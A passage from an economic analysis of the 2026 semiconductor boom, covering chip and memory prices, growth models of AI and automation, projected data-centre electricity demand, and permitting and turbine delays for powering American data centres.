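If memory prices returned to their 2025 level, most of the boom in sales would disappear even if the industry made just as many chips. The memory produced in 2026 would sell for about $271 billion instead of $1,023 billion, and total chip sales would fall 42%, from $1.80 trillion to about $1.05 trillion. That would still be about 32% more than in 2025.

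Gartner expects the price surge to end, calling it "profound, but not perennial" (quoted in Network World). In April it expected no meaningful relief before late 2027, and in August it expected supply to stay tight during 2027 even as new capacity opened. Many chip-makers have signed long-term agreements with customers, mainly for memory and AI processors, according to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu dự báo đạt quy mô* (2026). These agreements could slow a fall in sales, as long as the customers can pay.

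Demand has also become more concentrated. Gartner expects AI data centres and the equipment around them to provide 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030, so a cut in AI spending would hurt the industry more each year. Báo Mới says such a cut could follow stricter regulation of data centres after the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections, or trouble with the funding that customers use to buy Nvidia's chips. Investors are also nervous. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reports that an index of American-listed chip companies fell by 12.25% two days after the record third-quarter sales were released, but found no established link between the two events.

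The factories that chip-makers build during the boom would remain even if prices fell. High prices give chip-makers the money and a reason to expand, so a rise in prices can come before a rise in output. Sales of chip-making equipment are an early sign of this expansion. According to SEMI, they were 23% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% higher in the third, when they reached $48.8 billion, the third quarterly record in a row (SEMI, 2026).

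In July, SEMI (2026) forecast equipment sales of $165.9 billion in 2026 and $229 billion in 2028, which implies growth of about 19% a year from 2025 to 2028. If equipment purchases have to keep pace with chip output, the 30% scenario requires about $297 billion in 2028, nearly a third more than SEMI forecast. The forecast may already be too low, since third-quarter sales were running at an annual rate of $195 billion. But growth in spending will overstate growth in capacity if machines are becoming more expensive, and SEMI attributes part of the boom to increasingly complex chips that need more equipment to make.

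## Can one fast-growing industry pull the rest of the economy with it?

More chips can raise economic growth in two ways. They add to the chip industry's own output, which the calculations so far have measured. They also let computers do more work in other industries, such as checking a bank's payments for fraud or simulating a carmaker's crash tests, and that work counts toward the output of the bank and the carmaker.

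To estimate the second contribution, economists multiply the growth of the computing stock by computers' share of income, which is the part of businesses' value added that pays for the use of computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports a share of 3.0% for American private business. At that share, a computing stock that grows by 30% a year adds about 0.9 percentage points to economic growth. The chip industry, growing at the same rate from its 2025 size, would add only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

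The world's computing capacity has grown by tens of percent a year for decades, so ordinary economic growth already includes a contribution from it. For economic growth to speed up, computing capacity must grow faster than it has in the past, or computers' share of income must rise.

### Why the share may fall

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s Dourado's point that fast-improving industries tend to become a smaller part of GDP. A barber gives about as many haircuts an hour as barbers did in 1970, but a barbershop has to pay enough to keep its staff from leaving for better-paid jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to chips. If a growing share of people's spending goes on haircuts, the economy's growth rate moves towards that of its slowest industries. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

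Whether it happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is roughly the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If computing becomes *k* times cheaper relative to everything else, then:

relative quantity is multiplied by *k*^σ

relative spending is multiplied by *k*^(σ − 1)

Suppose people spend $5 of every $100 on computing, and then its price relative to other goods falls by 99%. The last column of the table shows how much a further 30% increase in computing output would add to growth in the whole economy.

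| Elasticity | Computing bought, relative to other goods | Computing's share of spending | Points added by another 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 100 times as much | 5% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 34% | 10.3 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the industry is less able to raise growth in the whole economy after computing grows tenfold than it was before. The earlier year-by-year table held chip prices fixed while output grew rapidly, which is equivalent to assuming an infinite elasticity. Prices could also stay fixed if buyers kept finding new uses for chips fast enough.

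### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an elasticity above one. He first compared prices with spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Over the whole period, categories that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share of spending, as Baumol's argument predicts. In a group of industries with reliable data, this effect slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol.

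Among information products, information equipment became 21% cheaper a year on average and gained share, whereas video equipment became 11% cheaper a year and lost share. For computers, Nordhaus found that an elasticity of 1.25 fitted well. With relative prices falling by 10% a year, that elasticity implies that computers' share of consumption would rise from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened. Yet this rise added only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth, so even an elasticity above one can take a very long time to have much effect on overall growth.

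His other tests concerned how easily businesses can replace labour with computers in production. He simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stayed moderate for decades and then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. In an economy on this path, productivity should grow faster, the price of capital goods should fall faster, capital's share of national income should rise, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

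Productivity growth had not accelerated, and neither had the fall in capital prices. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson counted four of the six predictions as rejected. Information assets' share of the capital stock had risen, but it was still only 6 or 7%, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. Capital's share of national income had also risen, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus calculated that at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, and growth in his simulation passed 20% a year only when the share was near that level.

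In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated several of these tests and reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. The researchers rated the growth of output and productivity as neutral evidence, the share of information equipment in business equipment as mild evidence, and capital's share of income as strong evidence. "Strong" means only that the figure is higher than in 95% of simulations in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level, so a steady trend that began before modern AI can qualify. The information-equipment share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s.

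One of the Stanford measures directly relevant to chips traces each dollar spent on electronics back through the supply chain to calculate how much ends up with the owners of capital instead of with workers. This share is flat or slightly falling, whereas it would rise towards 100% if machines were taking over the making of machines.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti built the most detailed recent model of why growth might stay slow. They treat production as a long list of tasks. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. Every task is essential, and having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, about the average that a review of earlier research found between capital and labour. Other recent estimates they cite range from 0.4 to 0.7.

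Suppose machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, the model gives:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. At the same elasticity, the formula gives a gain of about 19% (they report 18%). The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples.

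The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. They are a third of the economy's inputs, so if they were all as useful in the remaining tasks as in their old ones, they could raise the output of those tasks by half. The total gain would then be nearly 80%, even at an elasticity of 0.3. But an accountant may not be much use as an electrician, so the true gain is probably well below that.

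The long-run part of the model starts from American history. Since 1950, machines have taken over nearly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, and have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87% less.

Jones and Tonetti project two futures. In both, better machines produce new ideas, which produce better machines. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth rises only from 2.0% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040, and explodes before 2060, unless people are always needed for some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers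 preliminary, and in a later version, growth in the fast case reaches 13% in 2040.

The estimate of past automation is the least certain part of Jones and Tonetti's analysis. They obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. When they halve the automation rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their account of the past and the slow future they derive from it both depend on that rate.

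Critics object more to the assumption that automation will stay slow. McCluskey, writing in Bayesian Investor, notes that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He thinks nearly all of his disagreement with Jones is about when robots will match a typical worker. He expects this around 2030, whereas on the slow path it happens in the 2040s or later. He says Jones and Tonetti's model should produce his growth rates if they use his dates.

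Coey (2026) adds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI. New ideas improve every task at a preset rate, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that slow everything else down, even though those would be the most profitable to improve. The model also has no digital workers whose number grows with investment. Adding them could remove the main limit on growth, the slow increase in the supply of human labour.

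### Computers as workers

The case for fast growth begins by counting AI as labour. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak adds AI workers to the American labour force of about 160 million. He assumes that output is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.6. Ten million AI workers would then raise GDP by about 4%, and 160 million would raise it by about 50%, even with no new machinery for them to use.

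Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, go further and let the economy build both. In one of their models, people save a fraction *s* of output each year and spend it partly on ordinary capital and partly on AI workers, each of which costs *c* dollars in computing and electricity. Technology does not improve at all. Output grows by more than 30% a year if:

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

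They estimate *c* by dividing the computing power of a human brain, which they take to be 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the amount of computing a dollar buys. This gives about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, growth passes 30% if people save at least 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. A delay of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduces growth only slightly, so the slow construction Dourado complains about would not overturn their result on its own.

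But the result depends heavily on *c*. In the formula, growth is proportional to *s* divided by *c*^0.7, so at the same saving rate, growth would fall to 6% if an AI worker cost $150,000. AI Impacts' mid-range estimate for a brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second, is a thousand times higher than the model's. With that estimate and the same hardware prices, growth would be about 0.25%. The model also assumes that AI workers wear out at much less than 30% a year. If computers last four years, a quarter of them need replacing each year, so to grow from 100 AI workers to 130 in a year, an economy has to build 55 instead of 30.

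Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument uses the same loop between output, workers and ideas that McCluskey relied on. Because a discovery can benefit every factory at once, they find that the loop makes growth accelerate even if doubling all the machines and AI workers, with no new discoveries, would raise output by only about 60%. The argument can therefore hold even if land and other inputs that nobody can double limit output somewhat.

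Erdil and Besiroglu name land, energy and capital as possible bottlenecks because their supply may be hard to expand quickly. They do not think such limits rule out explosive growth, and complain that people who raise them rarely calculate how much growth the limits would still allow. But their own equation is a lenient test, because in it a scarce input can slow growth but never stop it. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.3 instead, a fixed supply of energy would cap output unless producers learned to use less of it. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

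Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that computers used to do too narrow a range of things for billions of times more computing to transform the economy, even if computers are a kind of labour. They replaced the clerks who did arithmetic for a living, but a billion times more arithmetic was not worth a billion times the clerks' wages, because nothing else grew as fast. Doubling the number of people is different, since people can do all the tasks an economy needs.

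He adds that there was very little computing to begin with. By his estimate, one Nvidia H100 processor, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, performs about as much computation as a human brain. Adding ten million of them to the world's eight billion brains would increase total computation by about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains, and he sees no reason why doubling their number should have doubled the economy.

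Historically, doubling the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15%. Shulman expects that as AI learns to do more kinds of work, doubling the amount of computing will at least double revenue. If revenue exactly doubled, the price of computing would hold steady however much people bought, as the earlier year-by-year table assumed. The incentive to make chips would be enormous at first. A processor that did the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, without sleep or holidays, would earn $876,000 a year at today's wages, although those wages would fall as the processors multiplied.

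Baumol's argument would still hold if people insisted on human service in fields such as childcare. Shulman doubts they would, because a robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children and provide medical care in an emergency. To pay for a human nanny, a parent on a similar income would have to work about as many hours as the nanny did. Shulman may be underrating how much parents value human care, and nobody can test his claim until such robots exist.

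### The assumption that decides it

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon computers and robots will be able to do nearly all the tasks in production. As long as people must do some of them, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks holds growth back. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, automating 95% of tasks without limit and at no cost would multiply output by about 3.6, not counting the gain from displaced workers moving to the remaining 5%. Spread over 20 years, that would add more than 6 percentage points a year to growth. The boost would then fade unless machines took over the remaining tasks too.

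The historical estimates favour the sceptics. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a perfect substitute for labour in one case, but notes that this requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. However, those estimates describe how well past machines replaced people when machines could do only some of the work, and the optimists claim that future machines will be different.

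Computers' share of income is a more direct test. Jones and Tonetti show that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, which they take as a sign of a low elasticity. But the fall is surprisingly small. If the relative price of computing fell by 10% a year from 2000, an elasticity of 0.3 alone would have cut the share to less than 1%. New uses for computers must have made up much of the difference. So far these uses have come slightly too slowly to keep the share from falling, and AI would not have to speed them up very much to make it rise.

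The chip boom of 2026 cannot settle this question, because chips' share of spending rose along with their prices, as happens in a shortage when demand is inelastic. Better evidence would be a share that kept rising for years while the price of a given amount of computing fell.

Progress in AI is faster than in any earlier kind of automation, at least on the tasks that researchers can easily measure. Barak assumes that the share of tasks AI cannot do halves every six months, which would take an industry from half its tasks automated to 97% in two years. He calls this assumption extremely aggressive. It is based on tests by the research organisation METR that mostly involve writing software, and it leaves out the time businesses take to adopt new tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reviews the research and sets the slow forecasts beside a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. According to that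 review, growth in the model can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

McCluskey argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That is true only if people and machines can expand the supply of whatever remains scarce. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, points out in Conversable Economist (2026) that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so producing energy and physical goods will still run into scarcity. Energy is the hardest of these limits to avoid, because every AI worker needs electricity. Unless the amount each one needs fell, the AI workforce could grow no faster than its power supply, however many chips the factories made.

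## How much electricity would a much larger stock of chips use?

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's total. If their use grew in step with chip output, by 2030 it would equal about 5% of forecast world electricity use in the 30% scenario and nearly half in the 100% scenario. More efficient chips could lower those figures a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much power the new chips draw.

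### What data centres use now

Most of the standard figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on energy. It estimated that data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures in Changemakr Asia (2026).

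In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised that to 1,000 TWh and attributed about 75% of the increase to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The new figure would be about 3% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

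These totals are estimates, since nobody meters all the world's data centres. According to Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, the IEA extended an American method to the whole world. The method starts from shipments of computing equipment, then makes assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used and how much extra power the buildings need. Mytton considers it the best technical baseline for American demand, but warns that the result is sensitive to these assumptions and to the number of AI processors shipped.

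Applied Materials, which sells chip-making machines, expects data centres to use 12% of the world's electricity by 2030, four times the share the IEA forecasts. Its report, *Sustainable Energy Abundance for AI* (Bajikar, Shah and colleagues), attributes the difference to the company's assumptions about how AI will develop. In 2018, according to the report, the company thought AI in data centres might use 10–15% of the world's electricity "within a few years". Seven years later, all data centres together used less than 2%.

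The world's data centres can draw 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. But they use 485 TWh a year, an average of 55 GW, or 46% of their current capacity. This is partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

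The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power. Business Today (2026) gives almost the same figure, 29.6 GW, from a Stanford report, and attributes 11.8 GW of it to the chips themselves. Epoch AI uses the same ratio of total power to chip power, 2.5, so the Stanford figure is probably not an independent check. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite and put their capacity at 17 GW in September 2026, but many AI chips are in other buildings.

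### From chips to gigawatts

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the kind of arithmetic that AI requires. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, by Alex de Vries, estimates that Nvidia and AMD together made about 4 million of their leading models in 2024, up from 1.25 million in 2023. Most of them were Nvidia's H100 and H200, which draw up to 700 watts each. The electricity needed to run that year's production is then:

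4 million chips × 0.7 kW = 2.8 GW for the chips

2.8 GW × 2.5 = 7 GW for the whole data centre

7 GW × 70% = 4.9 GW on average

4.9 GW × 8,760 hours = 43 TWh a year

Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 covers the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the losses in converting power. It is based on one recent Nvidia system, so other sites will differ. A large part of the extra electricity is used to move data. SEMI's *AI & Energy* (2026) notes that sending bits between chips, circuit boards and machines can take far more energy than the calculations.

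The 70% is an assumption, though the IEA's projections give it some support. If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, the increase is twice what they used in 2025. If that increase is 75% of the 515 TWh increase for all data centres, they used about 190 TWh in 2025, an average of 22 GW. This is 73% of Epoch AI's 30 GW. The comparison is rough, because the stock of chips was much smaller at the start of the year and the IEA counts whole data centres.

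The count of 4 million chips is probably too low. De Vries estimated it from the capacity of the factories that package processors and memory together, assuming that each packaging wafer yields only nine H100s. But his figures for Nvidia's next generation, which puts two processors in each package, imply 14 packages per wafer, or 28 processors. He also left out the chips that Google designs for itself.

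The faster chip production grows, the less electricity use depends on how long chips stay in service. If owners keep chips for five years and output is steady, the stock in use is five times a year's production. If output grows by 30% a year, the stock is 3.2 times the latest year's production. With 100% growth it is 1.9 times, so more than half of the chips running are less than a year old. Keeping chips for ten years instead of five would raise electricity use by about 27% with 30% growth and by 3% with 100% growth.

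Spending on data centres gives a roughly similar estimate. A leading AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers, according to IEA (2026). Worldwide investment in data centres was $565 billion in 2025, enough for about 13 GW at $45 billion per gigawatt. By comparison, Epoch AI's figures suggest that manufacturers sold about 17 GW of AI chips that year, including some that did not yet have a data centre to house them.

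If $25 billion of the $45 billion goes on processors and memory, each $1 billion of AI chips adds about 40 megawatts of capacity. This ratio holds only at 2025 prices. Memory prices rose so much in 2026 that the same money bought far less capacity. Applying the 2025 ratio to 2026 chip sales would therefore greatly overestimate the new load.

### What efficiency changes

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, because more people used AI and some newer uses, such as making video or having a program work through a long job alone, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

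Hardware efficiency improves much more slowly than tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Each watt therefore did about a third more computation than the year before. The rest of the fall in energy per task must come mainly from software, such as smaller models that answer as well as larger ones did.

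Even the hardware gain does not automatically reduce the load. If a factory replaces a 700-watt chip with a 1,000-watt chip that does twice the work, computation per watt rises by 40%. But if the factory makes the same number of chips, each year's output needs 43% more electricity to run. To hold the load down, chip-makers have to use the improvement to make chips that draw less power, or make fewer chips. In recent years buyers have wanted the extra computation instead. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

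Electricity use therefore depends on the watts needed per unit of chip output, and that figure depends on how we measure output. If statisticians count a chip that does twice the work as two chips, watts per unit fall as fast as efficiency improves, by about 25% a year at the OpenAI rate. If output means chip sales at steady prices, as in the earlier table of growth rates, watts per unit may hardly fall at all. Chip sales grew by 11.5% a year from 2022 to 2025. Data-centre electricity use had been growing by 12% a year before it rose by 17% in 2025, so it at least kept pace with sales despite the efficiency gains.

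The efficiency of silicon chips has a limit, because each operation has to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and some current leaks even when nothing switches. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the minimum energy for these and estimates that the best possible chips of the present type would be about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. If computation per watt grew by a third each year, chips would reach that limit around 2041. The estimate covers only processors, so the energy for moving data between machines could limit efficiency sooner.

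### The two scenarios in 2030 and 2035

The next table multiplies the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 by the growth in chip output, under three assumptions about watts per unit. The percentages are relative to the electricity that the IEA expects the whole world to use, which is 33,600 TWh in 2030 and about 39,000 TWh in 2035. The 2035 figure follows from an IEA projection, in POWER's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces*, that demand will grow by 10,000 TWh in ten years.

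| Watts per unit of chip output | 30% scenario, 2030 | 30% scenario, 2035 | 100% scenario, 2030 | 100% scenario, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,800 TWh (5%) | 6,700 TWh (17%) | 15,500 TWh (46%) | 497,000 TWh (13 times) |
| Fall 10% a year | 1,060 TWh (3%) | 2,330 TWh (6%) | 9,200 TWh (27%) | 173,000 TWh (4.4 times) |
| Fall 25% a year | 430 TWh (1.3%) | 380 TWh (1%) | 3,700 TWh (11%) | 28,000 TWh (72%) |

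In the 30% scenario, the load is manageable at least until 2030. If watts per unit fall by 10% a year, the load almost exactly matches what the IEA expects. If they fall by 25% a year, it shrinks slightly because efficiency improves faster than output grows. By 2035, the load in the top row is far above official forecasts. In 2025, the IEA's main projection for 2035 was around 1,200 TWh, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030*.

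The 100% scenario soon needs more electricity than anyone plans to generate. The figure in its top row for 2035 is nearly three times the total energy humanity uses today. Even if all efficiency gains went into lowering the load, data centres would need almost as much electricity in 2035 as the whole world used in 2025. But McCluskey's faster scenario does not have to last until 2035 to change the world economy. In the earlier calculation, chips growing at that rate from 2025 added three percentage points to world economic growth by 2029, when the load would be between 2,500 and 7,800 TWh.

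The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity use will rise by 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,030 TWh. If watts per unit do not change, data centres need an extra 146 TWh in the first year of the 30% scenario, about a seventh of that growth, and an extra 485 TWh in the first year of the 100% scenario, nearly half of it.

The table starts from the electricity use of all data centres, so it assumes that future chips will use electricity in the same proportion as today's mix. As a check, the dollar method can be used with the assumption that all chip sales above the 2025 level go to AI data centres, at $25 billion of chips per gigawatt and an average load of 70%. Data centres would then use about 1,800 TWh in 2030 in the 30% scenario, the same as in the top row, and 11,600 TWh in the 100% scenario, a quarter less.

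### The claim that AI will need 700 GW

*Semicon China 2026* (Chen, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reports a much larger number from Mario Morales, AMD's head of corporate strategy, who warned that AI will need about 700 GW by 2030. The article describes this as more than twice today's global power capacity.

That comparison must be wrong. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3,260 GW, and the capacity of its power plants is higher still. So 700 GW is about a fifth of average use and a smaller fraction of capacity. It is also nearly six times the 120 GW capacity of the world's data centres, not twice.

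A capacity of 700 GW is not impossible in itself. At an average load of 70%, it would use 4,300 TWh a year, or 13% of the world's expected use in 2030, close to the forecast by Applied Materials. But to get there, AI capacity would have to grow by 88% a year from Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW. Even at Morales's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for facilities, which is well below the IEA's estimate, the new capacity would cost about $17 trillion. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment in data centres and their energy equipment by 2030. A more modest projection, from a report written with Epoch AI and covered by Modern Power Systems, is that AI capacity in the United States could pass 50 GW by 2030.

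### The electricity used to make chips

Chip factories also use a lot of electricity. Bajikar and colleagues cite forecasts that chip-making will emit 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases a year by 2030 if the industry does not change how it operates. If all of these emissions came from generating electricity, at about the world average of 0.45 kg per kWh, the factories would use 440 TWh a year, or 1.3% of the world's total. Actual electricity use should be lower, because some of the emissions are gases that escape from the factories.

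Making an AI chip takes much less electricity than using it. According to specifications listed by Greenpeace, an H100 has one 814-square-millimetre processor and 45 thin pieces of memory stacked beside it. If each piece is about 110 square millimetres, the memory takes six times as much silicon as the processor, and the whole package uses 8% of a standard wafer. Doubling this to allow for defects and wasted edges gives 16%.

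The industry used about 13 billion square inches of silicon in 2025, equal to nearly 120 million standard wafers. Dividing the 440 TWh among them gives 3,700 kWh per wafer, which works out to about 600 kWh for an H100. Once installed, the chip and its share of the data centre use that much in three weeks. Advanced wafers take more electricity to make than average ones, but even at three times the average, making the silicon would take only as much electricity as two months of operation, out of a five-year working life.

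When the stock of chips grows faster, manufacturing accounts for a larger share of the electricity, because more of the stock is new each year. On the same figures, making AI chips would add 2–5% to the electricity used to run them in the 30% scenario and 3–9% in the 100% scenario. These percentages leave out the electricity for making the servers and buildings and for purifying the raw silicon.

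### How much could an owner pay for electricity?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $45 billion, the middle of the IEA's range. If $30 billion goes on chips and other computer equipment that last five years, and $15 billion on buildings and electrical equipment that last fifteen, the owner has to recover $7 billion a year before interest. At full load, the data centre uses 8.76 TWh a year. The electricity prices in the table below are illustrative, and the lowest is typical of cheap industrial power.

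| Electricity price per megawatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Electricity's share of yearly cost | Rise in total cost over the $50 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | 6% | – |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | 11% | 6% |
| $200 | $1.75 billion | 20% | 18% |
| $400 | $3.50 billion | 33% | 41% |

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise an owner's total costs by only 6%. Counting interest, wages and repairs would make electricity's share even smaller. According to the IEA, a leading AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear plant, so building a nuclear plant of the same size would add only 10–20% to the cost of the project.

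Owners have even more reason to accept a high electricity price when they already have chips but no power to run them. A data centre that just breaks even with electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $850 in revenue for each megawatt-hour it uses. The chips and buildings cost the same whether they run or not, so at any electricity price below $850 the owner would lose less by running them than by leaving them idle. An owner facing years of delay for a grid connection could therefore pay much more for a supply that arrives sooner.

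The small electricity bill also weakens Morales's appeal to the Jevons paradox. Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, observed that more efficient steam engines could increase coal use, because they made steam power cheaper and people bought more of it. With electricity at 6% of the cost, halving the power a chip needs makes computing only 3% cheaper, which can't increase demand by much. Cheaper chips and better software lower the cost far more. A data centre that cannot get more power is an exception, because its owner uses every gain in efficiency to run more computation on the same connection, which keeps the load at the limit.

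The price of electricity will matter more if chips become cheap. If the price of a given chip fell by 40% a year for five years while its power needs stayed the same, the $25 billion of processors and memory in the data centre would cost about $2 billion. Electricity would then make up 15% of the yearly cost at $50 per megawatt-hour and 42% at $200. An owner can afford almost any reliable power supply today, but as the stock of chips becomes larger and cheaper, its growth will depend more on cheap electricity.

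## Is electricity or chip-making the tighter limit today?

At the end of 2026, the shortage of memory and advanced processors limits AI computing more than the shortage of electricity does. This is true even in the United States, where a new data centre may have to wait years for a grid connection, so many developers now build their own gas plants. The gap is larger in China, because it builds power plants quickly but cannot easily get the best chips.

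### From a plan to a powered building

Dourado claimed that the main obstacle in energy is deployment, not technology. The table gives current waiting times for the slower steps in powering a large American data centre, taken from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and energy to the industry, published both.

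| Step | Time in 2026 | Earlier norm |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for generators on the site | A year or more, even in the fastest states | – |
| Grid connection | Dates promised for 2027 often slip to 2029 or 2030 | – |
| Power-plant transformer | 3–4 years | 18 months |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | 18 months |
| Whole gas plant | At least 4 years, and up to 6 for the most efficient type | 2 years |
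| A 13-mile gas pipeline in Louisiana | 19 months | – |

Developers can take several of these steps at once, so the slowest one determines the opening date. For a new gas plant, the slowest step is often getting the turbine. By September, the big turbine makers had no open order slots until after 2030. A buyer can get a turbine sooner by taking over another customer's order. In one publicly known deal, this cost 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

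Location matters mostly because it determines which rules apply. Elon Musk's company xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to a year as "temporary" units without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

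Air permits are hard to get for large plants because the strictest federal review usually starts at 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate the nitrogen oxides from a fairly clean gas plant that runs without pause:

250 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.1 grams per kWh = 219 tonnes, or 241 American tons

A gigawatt plant of the same kind would emit almost four times the limit. The developer of Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, tried to avoid the review by splitting its generators into two plants and promising to keep each just below 250 tons. State officials found they could not enforce limits set so close to 250 tons. After about 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. In August the state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceedings. The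 pipeline that will supply the gas was due that month but did not yet have an approved route.

Project Jupiter closely fits Dourado's description, but wider evidence from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, is more mixed. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects after signing connection agreements. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%, so most of the changes would have happened even without permitting problems.

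The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* is closer to Dourado's position. It argues that the United States is technically capable of building the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. The wait for turbines counts against this, since faster permits don't make turbines arrive sooner. Workers are also scarce, and SemiAnalysis expects data-centre construction to be short of 288,000 people in 2027.

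### How much the American grid can still supply

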